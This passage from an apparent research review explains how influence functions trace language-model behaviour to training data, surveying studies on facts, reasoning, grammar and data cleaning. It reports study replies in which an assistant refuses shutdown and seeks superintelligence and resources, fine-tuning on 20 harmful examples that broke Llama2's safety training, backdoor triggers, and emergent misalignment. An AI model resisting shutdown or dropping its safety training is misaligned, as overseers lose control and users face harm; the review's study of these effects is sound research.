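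| Chang and colleagues, 2024 | 8 billion | All 160 billion tokens of C4 |
| *LoRIF*, 2026 | 70 billion | Fine-tuning data, with up to 3.8 million examples per experiment |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | 110 billion | 512 sequences, as a speed test |

Chang and colleagues still appear to have run the largest search of a complete pretraining corpus. They trained the model on C4 themselves, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. They compared all 365 million passages with each of 5,415 queries, without filtering by words, and the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Searching only a sample remains common, even for much smaller models. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens but searched a sample of about 5 million sentences.

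Some researchers are trying to avoid computing most of the training gradients. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a 68-million-parameter text encoder to predict the gradient cosines of a 4-billion-parameter model from the text alone. The encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra did on the larger model. However, it did much worse on kinds of text missing from its own training data, and the cosines it learned to predict ignore curvature.

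For the largest training sets, the main obstacles are storage and access to the data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 90 times as many as C4 contains. At TrackStar's rate, the stored gradients would occupy about 8 petabytes, and computing them would take roughly as much compute as another pass through the training data. Meta could consider doing this, but outsiders do not have the training set. Choe and colleagues instead searched public web text, assuming that Llama had probably seen most of it.

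## What have influence studies found about how language models learn from their data?

Grosse and colleagues searched millions of training sequences to find out what kinds of text a language model's answers depend on. They used the same queries for four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each query was a prompt and a completion, and many of the completions were written by an AI assistant. A training sequence's score estimates how much one extra copy of it would raise the log-probability of the completion, so helpful text again has a positive score. A score of 0.1 means the extra copy would make the completion about 11% more likely, and a score of 1 means it would make it 2.7 times as likely.

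The scores approximate the PBRF, so the findings about learning hold only to the extent that small changes to the finished model reflect what happens during training.

### Many small contributions

For most queries, the highest scores follow a power law, so each doubling of the score makes sequences rarer by about the same factor. Very high scores are therefore much more common than in a bell curve, and a larger search would probably keep finding higher ones. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues suspect that these figures understate the concentration, because many sequences may push the completion's probability up or down almost at random, and a sum of only the positive scores counts half of that noise as influence.

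No single training sequence had a large influence on the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model. Influence scores above 0.1 were rare, and none exceeded 1. If a completion has a log-probability of −50, a sequence with a score of 0.1 would raise it only to −49.9. The model must therefore have learned to produce such completions from a great many sequences, and deleting the few most influential ones would hardly change its behaviour.

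The assistant did not seem to be copying either. Grosse and colleagues searched for sequences that shared words with its replies and found no clear case of a copied sentence. To check that the method could detect copying, they tried six famous passages, and the top sequences always contained the exact text. For one of these, the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence quoted the line in full but scored only 0.009. The model probably predicts that line with near certainty already, so another copy would add little. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model learned little from texts of that kind.

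### From shared words to shared themes

Small and large models differed most clearly in how their most influential training sequences related to the query. In the shutdown query, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and regrets that the crew can't stay. Another top sequence, which didn't involve a machine, described a man close to death in a desert.

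Other queries showed the same pattern:

| Query | A top text for the 810-million-parameter model | A top text for the 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to be shut down | A government with no right to "continue existing" | Hal's farewell to the crew |
| Joke about Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | Political satire |
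| Sum about a girl who sells clips | A lawsuit over the clips that secured a lift | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
| Search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

Simple facts were an exception. For the query stating that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation, even the smallest model's most influential sequences often contained that fact.

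Influence between languages also increased with model size. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown query and one other into Korean and Turkish, then measured how strongly the ten English sequences most influential for the original queries influenced the translations. These sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but had more in larger models.

If the scores are right, larger models learn ideas that they can apply in new wording or another language, and a search for matching words will miss much of what shaped them. But part of the difference between models may come from the test itself. Every model was given the same replies, including those written by a larger assistant, many of which a small model would have been unlikely to produce. For these replies, the small model's scores measure which texts would make an unlikely reply slightly more likely,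 and texts that contain the same unusual words are an obvious way to do that.

Grosse and colleagues also filtered their examples, usually setting aside sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether such sequences are errors or real influences that people fail to understand. Crowdworkers who saw the top sequences, including those that failed the filter, judged most of them relevant to the query.

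An EK-FAC score is the sum of contributions from each layer. On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers of the largest model, but this varied by query. Influence was concentrated in the upper layers, which are closest to the output, for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, programming and translation.

Grosse and colleagues then ranked training sequences by influence using only a third of the layers at a time. In one query, the assistant says it wants to become superintelligent and gather resources so that it can "survive and thrive". The top text for the upper layers was about companies that "survive and thrive" in a changing market, and the top text for the lower layers was about fake "superintelligent" video. The top text for the middle layers was an essay arguing that a machine with any goal would resist being switched off. This suggests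 that the middle layers hold the most abstract knowledge, and that methods that save computation by scoring only the last layer will miss it.

### The order of words

The most influential training sequences for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" all mentioned the presidency before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested whether this order mattered by inventing a fact no model could already know, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote possible training sentences and calculated each one's influence on a query stating this fact.

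Rewording a sentence hardly changed its influence score as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first lowered the score considerably. Removing the mention of the presidency from the reversed sentence did not change the score further, so all the remaining influence came from the name rather than its connection to the office.

The same effect appeared in translation. One sequence of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese translation, had an influence score of 0.116 for an English-to-Chinese query. Reversing the order of the languages reduced the score to 0.030, not much higher than the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

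Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, and its upper layers work out the next words. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" would then change how the model reads the name, but not how likely it is to predict the name. If so, a model that learns a fact in one direction may be unable to recall it in the other, and developers would need training text that states the fact in both directions. However, influence functions cannot describe learning that requires several layers to change together, so full training might still teach a model to reverse a fact.

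### Imitation or planning?

A reply such as the refusal to be shut down has at least two possible explanations. The model may be imitating characters in its training text, or it may have goals and have worked out that shutdown would prevent it from achieving them. These explanations call for different fixes, since changing the training text might stop the imitation but would be less likely to remove an ability to plan.

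Grosse and colleagues examined three replies in which the assistant spoke like a dangerous AI. For the reply about being shut down, the largest model's most influential training sequences were mostly science fiction about machines that behave like people. For the replies about superintelligence and a plan to make as many paperclips as possible, they were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Many discussed the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal regardless of the harm.

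None of the three replies repeated a training sentence almost word for word, and none of the top sequences showed complex planning. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model imitated at an abstract level, but they call their evidence against planning weak. That caution is justified because if a model learned to plan from millions of ordinary texts, each would have a tiny score and none would reach the top of the list. The articles about AI risk would still rank highly because they share the reply's subject.

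### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same EK-FAC method to compare how models recall facts with how they solve simple mathematical problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, and the researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each answer. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line through two points for both.

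The researchers searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for the answers. For the slope questions, they also searched the top 100 for code or mathematics explaining how to calculate a slope.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

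One such document was a short JavaScript program that returns the equation of the line through any two points. It shows how to calculate a slope but doesn't contain the answer to any specific slope question.

Ruis and colleagues also compared the scores of all 5 million documents between pairs of questions. The scores were usually correlated for questions of the same mathematical type, so a document that helped the models calculate one slope also tended to help them calculate another. For most pairs of factual questions, the scores were not correlated. To test whether similar wording explained the correlation, the researchers wrote control questions that were worded like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. These mostly showed no correlation, although some of the original correlation seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

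Together, these results suggest that the models learned general methods for the mathematical problems instead of memorising answers. If so, developers may not need training data that covers every possible problem and could concentrate on text that demonstrates a wide range of methods.

The evidence from missing answers is weaker than the table suggests, because an answer can't reach the top 500 if it isn't among the documents searched. Ruis and colleagues checked this by searching a random part of the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps that had not reached the top 500, but they found a complete answer for only one. For all the slope and equation questions, they found answers to only three steps. A keyword search can miss answers, but for these two types there is little sign that answers were available to the models. The correlations between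 questions are stronger evidence because they don't have this problem.

For the larger model, the highest-scoring documents accounted for a greater share of the positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, the reverse of what one might expect if reasoning draws on a broader range of text. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they also suspect noise, since the top document for the most concentrated query was unrelated to it. Code was over-represented both among the documents that most helped reasoning and among those that most harmed it. The scores therefore support the claim that code matters for reasoning, but not that more code is better.

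### Why add up the scores?

A single document's effect is usually too small to measure by retraining, and its influence score contains errors from several approximations. Removing thousands of documents together can have a measurable effect. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, averaging the scores makes the random error 100 times smaller, but it does not reduce errors that all the documents share.

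Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used averages to map which parts of a training corpus support which abilities. They chose OLMo3-7B because its developers have published the training data as well as the model. Automatic classifiers sorted web pages and other documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 bins such as "social life, question-and-answer forum". The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.7 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar. They then averaged the scores in each bin for four multiple-choice tests:

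- SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations;
- ARC-Challenge, which asks science questions that need reasoning;
- the social science questions in MMLU, a large test of knowledge;
- the science and mathematics questions in MMLU.

The social science knowledge test had much more in common with the two science tests than with SocialIQA, the other social test. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the study's project page, gives the correlations between the tests' scores across the 576 bins. The social science and science tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other, and of only 0.06 to 0.22 with SocialIQA. Those three tests drew mainly on documentation and technical text. SocialIQA drew on a wider range that included literature, social life, customer support and discussion forums.

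The most extreme bin for SocialIQA combined literature as a topic with customer support as a format. Its average score was 16 standard deviations above the mean for all bins, but below the mean on the other three tests. The bin's connection to social reasoning is not obvious, and readers could easily take the label "literature" to mean that the model learned social reasoning from novels.

The averages also describe a typical document in each bin, not the bin's total contribution to training. The largest bin in the full corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample gives nearly all bins the same weight. Suppose a small bin has 10,000 documents with an average score of 1, and a large one has 100 million with an average of 0.1. The large bin's total score is 1,000 times as high, even though the small bin looks ten times as important on the map.

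Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose what it learned from chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. According to the study's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), they compared the damage from unlearning the 200 highest-scoring documents in a topic with the damage from unlearning 1,000 random documents in the same topic. They did this three times for each of the 24 topics.

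| Test | Median extra loss of accuracy from unlearning high-scoring documents |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 |

The effect was clear for SocialIQA but weak or indistinguishable from zero for the two MMLU tests, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents did slightly more damage. Both sets of documents came from the same topic, so the check shows that the scores can pick out important documents within a topic, at least for SocialIQA, but it doesn't test the map itself. To test whether literature matters more than sport, the researchers would have to compare the damage from unlearning each topic.

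### Learning grammar from indirect evidence

Language models can learn a grammatical rule even when their training data contain no direct example of it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated which other sentences teach models the rule. They were able to retrain their models from scratch because the models had only 67 million parameters and learned from 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences.

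Dai and colleagues studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Passing or failing has no useful gradient, so they used as the query a smooth measure of how strongly the model preferred the grammatical sentence, averaged over several hundred pairs. They used hand-written rules to remove sentences that contained the phenomenon directly, then took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as indirect evidence.

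They then trained new models without those sentences, using the same starting parameters and data order as before. Accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for all 15 phenomena with each of five sets of starting parameters. The extra loss in accuracy ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Accuracy fell less when they removed the sentences that shared the most words with the test pairs, so shared vocabulary does not explain the result.

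Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but lowered accuracy on another phenomenon by only 0.3 points. Related phenomena, such as different kinds of agreement, shared more of their influential sentences. On average, 11.7% of the indirect evidence for one phenomenon was also indirect evidence for another in the same grammatical category, compared with 5.8% across categories and about 2.5% expected by chance.

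Many of the influential sentences had part of the relevant structure. One sentence that helped with "themselves" was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a plural subject with a matching pronoun, but lacks the clause that makes the test sentences difficult ("who left Victoria"). For the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the indirect evidence met the structural conditions in their rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. If this holds more widely, a model can learn a difficult construction from simpler sentences that each contain one part of it.

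In the five phenomena with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't show that indirect evidence generally matters more, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high scores, and many direct examples remained in the training data.

The largest losses also tended to come from phenomena the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A further drop in accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of lost grammatical knowledge, and may only reflect a shift in the models' preferences for certain words. The more moderate losses on well-learned phenomena are better evidence that the sentences selected by score had helped the models learn grammar.

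## Are the highest-scoring examples really responsible for a language model's behaviour?

Several of the studies above removed the text with the highest influence scores and measured the effect on the model. This can show that the removed text mattered, but not whether text with lower scores mattered more. The opposite approach starts with text that a model has been shown to depend on and checks whether that text scores highly.

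### Recovering text that a model needs

Sindlinger and colleagues took this approach in November 2026. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained two language models, one on a whole corpus and the other on the same corpus with the sentences that had the property removed. If only the first model answers a question correctly, its answer probably depends on the removed sentences. They then ranked the first model's training sentences by their influence on that question and counted how many of the top ten were among those removed from the second model's corpus.

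The models had the same design as GPT-2 and learned from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each question was a pair of sentences, and a model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. The pairs covered four constructions:

- "there" with a quantifier: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars";
- wh-islands, which limit how questions can be formed: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?";
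- negative polarity items, which usually need a negative context: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore";
- reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

With the largest corpus, removing a construction had these effects:

| Construction | Accuracy with all sentences | Accuracy without the construction | Pairs that only the full model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
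| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the models lost the ability almost completely in three of the four cases. The exception is "there", which is easy to learn, and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect their filter missed some of the relevant sentences.

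For the pairs in the last column, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the ungrammatical version from its influence on the grammatical one. The two versions are almost identical, so this cancels most of the influence that comes from a shared topic or vocabulary. The table gives the share of the top ten that came from the missing set.

| Construction | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity, no curvature |
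|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| Wh-islands | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| Negative polarity items | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Reflexives | 30% | 20% | 12% |

They also tried BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. It scored 100% on reflexives. On wh-islands it did about as well as K-FAC, and on the other two it did worse than the best influence method.

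BM25 got a perfect score because the two versions of a reflexive pair differ in a single word, so it returned sentences containing "himself", which were exactly the sentences the filter had removed. This doesn't show that word search is better at finding causes. K-FAC also gave high scores to sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun, and a model needs that connection to choose between "himself" and "herself". Removing the reflexives showed that the model needed them, but it may have needed other sentences too, so a precision of 30% doesn't mean that 70% of the results were wrong. To test whether those sentences mattered, the researchers would have to remove them too and retrain, as Dai, Zhou and colleagues did with indirect evidence for grammar.

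More worryingly, precision was only slightly lower on the reflexive and wh-island pairs that the model had not learned. The scores may partly reflect which constructions the query contains, whether or not the model learned anything from the sentences that share them. Lucky guesses may also blur the comparison between learned and unlearned pairs. A model that knew half of the reflexive pairs and guessed the rest would get 75% right, and a third of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. By the same reasoning, about 70% of the correct answers on wh-islands could be luck.

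Outside an experiment, there is rarely a matched wrong answer to subtract. Using only the grammatical sentence gave similar rankings for "there" and wh-islands, but was not enough for reflexives and negative polarity items.

### Which sentences teach a fact?

To study facts, Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia and tested them on completing statements such as "The capital of Poland is" from a list of options. They considered 3,221 facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten sentences. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence their filter found that named both entities. They also deleted sentences that named only one of them, if that entity was not too common.

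The full model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model got 261 of these wrong. The filtered model was therefore still right on about 60% of them, even though every sentence the filter could connect to them had been removed. The filter may have missed some wordings, and a model can also choose the right option because it has learned what kind of answer is likely. Removing text even corrected some answers. For example, once most mentions of "Warsaw" were gone from the corpus, it no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

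For the 261 facts that did depend on the missing text, at most 26% of the top ten sentences named both entities. For a smaller set of 52 facts from the other corpus, the highest figure was 35%. Both figures are low but far above chance. If 50 of the 5 million sentences searched name both Warsaw and Poland, ten sentences picked at random will include one of them about once in 10,000 attempts.

With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, while 19% named both. Many were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scoring by cosine, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. But a sentence that only mentions Buenos Aires may have helped cause the correct answer without teaching the model the fact, by making the model more likely to answer "Buenos Aires" to anything.

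These results come from one training run per corpus, and another run might have produced somewhat different rankings. The largest model had 356 million parameters. The researchers also chose constructions that plausibly depend on particular training sentences, while most of a large model's abilities may not.

Chang and colleagues found a similar split in a model with 8 billion parameters. For each factual query, they retrieved ten texts with BM25 and ten with TrackStar. They checked whether each text stated the fact, and they trained the finished model for one more step on each text to measure how much the probability of the right answer rose. BM25 was better at finding texts that stated the fact, and TrackStar at finding texts that raised the probability. Many of TrackStar's top results only reinforced a name, a common entity or a type of relation. The texts that stated the fact and those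 that raised the probability overlapped more as models grew and trained on more tokens.

The extra training step is a favourable test for TrackStar, because the product of two gradients estimates the effect of one more step. The test also measures what a text would add now, not what it contributed in the past. Text that a model has already learned well, like the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, adds little. The result therefore shows that TrackStar finds text that pushes the finished model towards an answer, which may not be the text it learned the answer from.

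Chang and colleagues also showed that a method's score can depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. Earlier work had asked methods to pick out the sentences that state a fact from among about 300 distractors. Each method's score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a correct sentence in fourth place earns 0.25. TRAK scored 0.401 with the small set of candidates and 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the drop largely to details of how TRAK calculates and scales its gradients, which did not show up as a problem in the small test.

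### Finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning offers a clearer test, because a few examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, on mixtures of 20 harmful examples and up to 230 harmless ones. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Llama2 complied with 0.24% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and about 90% after fine-tuning on a mixture. The harmful examples, as a group, were clearly responsible for the increase.

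Li and colleagues then took harmful replies from the fine-tuned models and checked how often the top-ranked training example was also harmful. They tested three influence methods: LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and gradient products without curvature. They compared these with RepSim, which measures how similar the model's internal activations are for two texts.

| Harmful share of the data | Influence methods, Llama2 | RepSim, Llama2 | Influence methods, Mistral | RepSim, Mistral |
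|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
| 25% | 29–53% | 98% | 8–35% | 98% |
| 8% | 0.1–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |

Random picks would match the percentage in the first column. With the smallest share of harmful data, the influence methods did worse than chance on Llama2, which suggests a systematic error rather than noise. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have topped most of the lists. In one case, the top result for a reply about insider trading was an explanation of linear regression.

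RepSim also did better at matching sentences by emotion and grammatical task, and at finding examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that makes a model misbehave. All the methods did well on simple arithmetic problems. RepSim's advantage shrank on longer lists of top-scoring examples. When 8% of Mistral's training data was harmful and each list had as many entries as there were harmful examples, RepSim found only 16% of the harmful examples, compared with 10 to 11% for the influence methods.

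The failures are serious, but Li and colleagues' explanations are less convincing. They argue, for instance, that influence functions track changes in parameters, which need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmless data moved its parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmful data, although only the harmful data broke its safety training. But an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, so two changes of the same size can have very different scores. A better-supported explanation is that the curvature correction had little effect, since LiSSA usually gave almost the same results as plain gradient products. The experiments did not include EK-FAC or TrackStar, so they don't show that every influence method would fail.

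The harmless examples covered subjects such as recycling paper, so they were easy to distinguish from instructions for crime. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added safe examples that looked like the unsafe ones, such as refusals of toxic requests. The attribution methods did substantially worse with these lookalikes. In its fact-tracing test, the benchmark paraphrases the text so that methods cannot succeed by matching words alone.

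No method did best on all of the benchmark's tasks, which also include choosing training data. Simpler techniques, including classifiers that don't use the model under study, sometimes matched or beat attribution. Someone who only wants to clean a dataset may therefore not need attribution. For the same reason, success at cleaning data is weak evidence that a method has found the causes of a model's behaviour.

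### Do attribution methods agree with each other?

If several methods accurately measured the same thing, they would rank training examples similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. The methods fell into four families, which used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within a family and little between families. Agreement between families varied by task but was similar across models.

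The low agreement is puzzling because methods from different families often perform about equally well in applications. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods agree on which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. To test this, they drew random pairs of training examples and used the difference between one method's scores to predict which example another method would score higher.

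Comparing pairs and comparing full rankings are less different than they sound. Kendall's correlation, one of their measures for comparing full rankings, is the share of pairs on which two methods agree minus the share on which they disagree. Agreement on 65% of pairs is therefore the same result as a Kendall correlation of 0.30, though 65% looks more impressive. Users mostly read the top few results, and two methods can agree on most random pairs while having no top results in common.

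Agreement between methods also wouldn't prove that they were right, since two gradient methods can share the same error. Disagreement is more informative, because if a gradient method and a word search identify different documents as the main cause of an answer, at least one of them is wrong about what retraining would show.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

A more direct check is to change the selected examples and train again. Luo, Wang and colleagues did this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), using four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstaining replies to 300 such questions. They then took the 2.5% with the highest scores, which should encourage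 abstention, and the 2.5% with the lowest, which should discourage it.

If the scores were right, deleting the highest-scoring examples would make a model abstain less, and doubling their weight would make it abstain more. The lowest-scoring examples would have the opposite effects. The actual effects were small and unstable, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either.

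Rewriting the same examples worked much better. Luo and colleagues kept each question but replaced the reply with one that declined to answer. The table shows how often the retrained models abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
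| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting replies to encourage answering had the opposite effect. In a separate experiment on refusing harmful requests, deleting examples again had little effect. On one test, OLMo2-7B's safety score was 0.792 with the original data and 0.784 after deleting either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring examples. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the score to 0.880, but also made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests. When the new replies encouraged compliance instead, the score fell to 0.334, but rewriting random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346. On another test, rewriting the chosen examples had a clearly larger effect than rewriting random ones.

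Luo and colleagues conclude that influential examples can be good places to intervene even if reweighting them achieves little. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that the original examples caused the behaviour. Many of the selected questions were about things nobody can know, so training on new replies to them is an obvious way to teach a model when to abstain. Rewriting an example shows that it can teach the model something new. Deletion tests whether the model depended on what the example originally taught, and the scores did badly on that test.

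Deletion worked much better in Dai, Zhou and colleagues' grammar experiment, which removed a similar share of the data. One likely reason is that they trained small models from scratch, so the models could learn grammar only from the remaining text. Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models, which may already have learned to abstain, and deleting fine-tuning examples cannot remove what a model learned in pretraining. Many of the remaining fine-tuning examples may also have had the same effect as the deleted ones, in which case no small set would have been essential.

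### Does a responsible example have to exist?

An attribution method always returns a top-ranked example, even if the model would have behaved the same way without it. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) investigated how often this happens in image generators. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Dai and Gifford kept the noise and any prompt fixed, removed one part of the training data at a time, and measured how much the generated picture changed. They define the counterfactual radius as the largest change any single removal can cause. If this radius is close to zero, no single part of the data is responsible for the picture.

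Retraining for every removal would have taken far too long, so Dai and Gifford built models from which an image's influence can be removed without retraining, using a method from their preprint *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). Each model is an ensemble of smaller diffusion models, which train separately on overlapping parts of the data and average their predictions. With four components, A to D, each image could go to a different pair. Switching off A and B removes the image that went to both. Every other image went to C, D or both, so the remaining components have together trained on all of them. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that 20 components would be enough for more than 180,000 images.

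Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. The more images an ensemble had learned from, the less its pictures changed when they removed one from the training data. The same was true when they removed all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. For example, when a model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture, the most similar training image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged. With 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the painter of the closest match changed the picture considerably.

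The effect of removing training data shrank as the dataset grew, even when the share removed stayed the same. Dai and Gifford tested this because a single image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. In a version with purely black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever training image they removed.

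MIT's *When AI art has no author* presents the technique as the first exact way to delete data efficiently at scale. But it is exact only for models built this way, and nobody can apply it to a finished commercial generator. Averaging several components might also dilute the effect of a single image. Dai and Gifford checked their finding by retraining 1,282 ordinary diffusion models and saw the same trend, but they used at most 1,024 training images. The evidence for larger datasets comes from the ensembles.

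The result also depends on what counts as one part of the data. In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai says that a model that had never seen David Hockney's paintings might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* by learning from parodies and other images that echo it. Removing an artist's own work therefore doesn't remove all of the artist's influence. Dai and Gifford note that a developer accused of copyright infringement might argue in its defence that the output can't be attributed to particular training data. As Dai puts it, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". But if the output stays the same when a work is removed, that shows only that the rest of the data was enough to produce a similar picture, and the original model may still have trained on the work.

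### What follows for language models

Dai and Gifford suspect that the effect comes from redundancy, because the features a model needs are spread over many training images. If so, the effect depends on the data rather than the type of model, and language models should show it too. They did not test this, but it is plausible for common knowledge and ordinary styles of writing, which appear in a vast number of documents. It would also fit the small scores that Grosse and colleagues found for even the most influential sequences. When a behaviour is learned from so many documents, a search for a single responsible one is likely to fail, however accurate the method is.

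Some outputs can still be traced to particular training examples. Dai and Gifford point out that large image generators reproduce a training image almost exactly at a rate of about one in a million. A language model that recites a phone number found in only one training document must have learned it there. Small fine-tuning datasets may also contain too little redundancy for the effect to appear.

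Measuring the effect in text would also be harder. If one fixes the random choices used to generate a reply, a tiny change in the model's probabilities will usually leave every word the same. Occasionally it will change one word, and the rest of the reply may then change completely, even though the removed document had almost no effect on the model. Most attribution methods avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of a fixed reply.

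The finding also doesn't rule out that a group of examples is responsible. Removing all the sentences with reflexives left a model guessing about them, even though removing any one of those sentences would probably have made no difference. Similarly, a few harmful examples were enough to undo Llama2's safety training. Influence scores can still be useful in such cases if members of the responsible group score highly, but a high score then means only that an example pushed the model in the same direction as many others. Sindlinger and colleagues could remove the whole group because they knew what its members had in common and could write a filter for it. Nobody can write such a filter for a behaviour that nobody can explain, and the highest-scoring examples may be the only clue to what the group is.

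## Can attribution find the training data behind unwanted behaviour?

Fine-tuning can give a model traits that its developers did not intend. For instance, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The developers want to find the examples that caused the trait, remove or correct them, and train again. If they have found the right examples, the retrained model should show less of the trait and do everything else as well as before.

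### Why a sample answer makes a poor query

To use an influence function, the developers need a query that represents the trait. The obvious choice is the log-probability of an answer that shows it, which is a sum over every token, and most tokens in a malicious answer are harmless. Suppose only five tokens of a 100-token answer carry dangerous financial advice. A training example that makes each of the other 95 tokens 1% more likely raises the log-probability by 0.95. One that makes each of the five dangerous tokens 10% more likely raises it by only 0.48, so an ordinary article about finance can outrank the harmful example.

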